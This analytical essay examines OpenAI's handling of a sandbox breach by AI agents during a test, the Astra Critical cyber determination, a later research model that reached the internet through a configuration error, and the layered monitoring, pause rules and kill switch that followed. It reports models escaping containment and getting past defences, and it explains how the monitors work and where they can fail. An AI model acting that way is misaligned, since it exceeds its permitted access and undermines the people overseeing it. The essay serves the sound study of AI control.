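OpenAI later tried one of its product safeguards on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' actions. If the company's own assessment is right, OpenAI already had the remedy but had not used it in the test. Using it would not have spoiled the measurements, because a safeguard can be set to raise an alarm without blocking anything. OpenAI has since run a test with its safeguards in this mode.

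### The Astra determination

Astra was not involved in the breach. On 7 August OpenAI announced that, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. It restricted the networks and tools Astra could use, strengthened protection of its weights, and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including training and testing. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

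The listed trigger therefore did its job. Doubt was enough to set it off, and OpenAI acted before Astra had harmed anybody.

OpenAI's response was milder than the one in its framework, however. The framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI paused a large share of the work, but some training and testing continued where it met the new requirements. The company could argue that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and that setting stricter requirements had arguably met the condition for ending a halt. The wording left OpenAI a lot of freedom on the second point, because the company both wrote the standard and judged its own compliance. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this point, but on 18 August it was still planning the update.

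OpenAI spent the rest of August gathering evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical level and concluded that the company's safeguards were good enough for release, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

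Some of the evidence for the safeguards is encouraging. OpenAI built a test out of the hardest tasks from the July evaluation, with tempting targets placed nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, went after the targets in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But this test was modelled on the last accident, so it is weaker evidence about a different one. In another test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one such request in 12 for the other layers of protection to catch.

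The July breach, which was not a listed trigger, probably made it easier for OpenAI to respond to the listed trigger it reached in August, the Critical level. By 7 August the company had spent more than two weeks strengthening its sandboxes and monitoring because of the breach. Without that work, it would have reached the Critical level with few of the new controls in place, and it might have had to choose between a real halt and a looser reading of the rule. OpenAI's better response in August may therefore not be due only to having a listed trigger.

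### What OpenAI improvised

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided, one workload at a time, what could safely restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The framework did not prescribe any of these measures for models at the High level.

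The company also widened its monitoring. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It works in stages:

1. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step as it produces text, and pass on anything suspicious.
2. More powerful automated systems examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, theft of data or attempts to defeat safeguards.
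3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing a problem.
4. If the model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the system calls in the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

The fourth step is a default branch, under which work stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue. On 27 June, before this rule, the work continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule would have been useful in July because teams can apply it without knowing what the model is doing or why.

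The rule still depends on what people count as a false alarm. In June, staff correctly traced the activity to a hacking test, and a team in a hurry could accept the same explanation again. Teams are also "expected" to pause, so the rule needs managers who will support them when an interrupted run turns out to have been harmless.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it watches, though this varies a lot between tasks. The estimate doesn't cover all the company's computing, but the monitoring is still a large, recurring computing load, and false alarms add to it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that similar safeguards in the product might interrupt customers' legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity.

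OpenAI had already gone beyond the framework in practice when it announced on 18 August that it would revise the document, because what it was seeing in its upcoming models called for an approach that "extends beyond" the current version.

### What has been added since

On 28 September, OpenAI then published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring structured safety documents before any leading-edge reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would become *safety cases*, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that something is safe enough. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it.

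On 20 September, another model, a research one still in training, got past the new defences by using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The earlier breach had led OpenAI to design its network controls so that one compromised component would not be enough to reach the internet, but the company missed this route. It stopped far more of its work than it had after the earlier breach, although this incident was much smaller.

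The fullest account of the new arrangements is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November. It organises the safeguards by stage instead of by level of ability:

- *Research*: OpenAI trains its leading models in sandboxes without live internet access.
- *Internal deployment*: staff can give a model wider access, including to the internet and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on testing its alignment beforehand and watching it closely.
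- *External deployment*: the safeguards also have to deal with misuse by customers.

This closes the gap that left the July test uncovered, because every model goes through the research stage, whatever level it is later found to have reached. The account also has a section on responding to and disclosing incidents.

Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Like the symptom-based procedures in nuclear power stations, this rule applies however the problem arose, and it depends on working instruments. OpenAI's technical report on the breach warns that models may attack the controls.

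OpenAI's new "Control Room" lets staff cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. It is built into the systems that run the models, so each research project doesn't need its own switch. A faster switch would have made little difference in July, though, because 23 days passed between the first alert and the decision to stop the test.

These documents add rules about stages alongside the Preparedness Framework's ability levels, which are still in use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find security flaws, to selected customers on 5 November and rated it Critical under the framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

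OpenAI has also brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to study its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One purpose is to find failures that OpenAI has not anticipated. Dewar recommends showing a list of assumptions to newcomers for the same reason.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one, and the first would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring ability with *perplexity* and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of ten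 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

A general measure like this could warn of dangers that nobody has listed, because it reflects a model's overall ability rather than one particular skill. But it would be hard to use as a trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki conceded that scores are difficult to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with its own code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

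### Did the framework fail?

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took the August announcement as an admission that the company's rulebook was out of date. There is a good case for going further and calling the breach a failure of the framework. As recently as May, OpenAI had described it as the foundation for managing the most serious risks from advanced AI. It covers models that misbehave on their own as well as people who misuse them, and its authors had identified escape from a sandbox as a danger. If a framework like that has nothing to say about a model escaping during a test, it has left out something within its own subject.

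The other reading is that the framework was never meant for events like this. It concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and the breach came nowhere near that. Most of its rules are about whether to release a model. Lesser incidents were the security team's job, and in unexpected cases managers were free to do more than the framework required, as they did. The framework also has a fast-track provision for risks that develop suddenly, under which the Safety Advisory Group urgently considers a report and its chair arranges an immediate response with the company's leaders.

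I would accept much of this as a description of the document, but it is too generous to the people using their judgement.

The on-call staff relied on judgement on 27 June, as did the investigators on 5 July, and both let the tests continue. The fast track didn't help either, because nobody asks for it until they recognise an emergency, and at OpenAI that took until 20 July. The company's judgement was much better afterwards, when the damage was public and everybody knew what kind of problem it was.

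California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises the question of how surprising the breach should have been. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, and OpenAI said in July that its review had found nothing else as serious. But if there were dozens of smaller incidents, OpenAI could have learned from them that its models were getting around restrictions during training and tests. It could then have written a rule for stopping a test when that happened, even without anticipating the breach.
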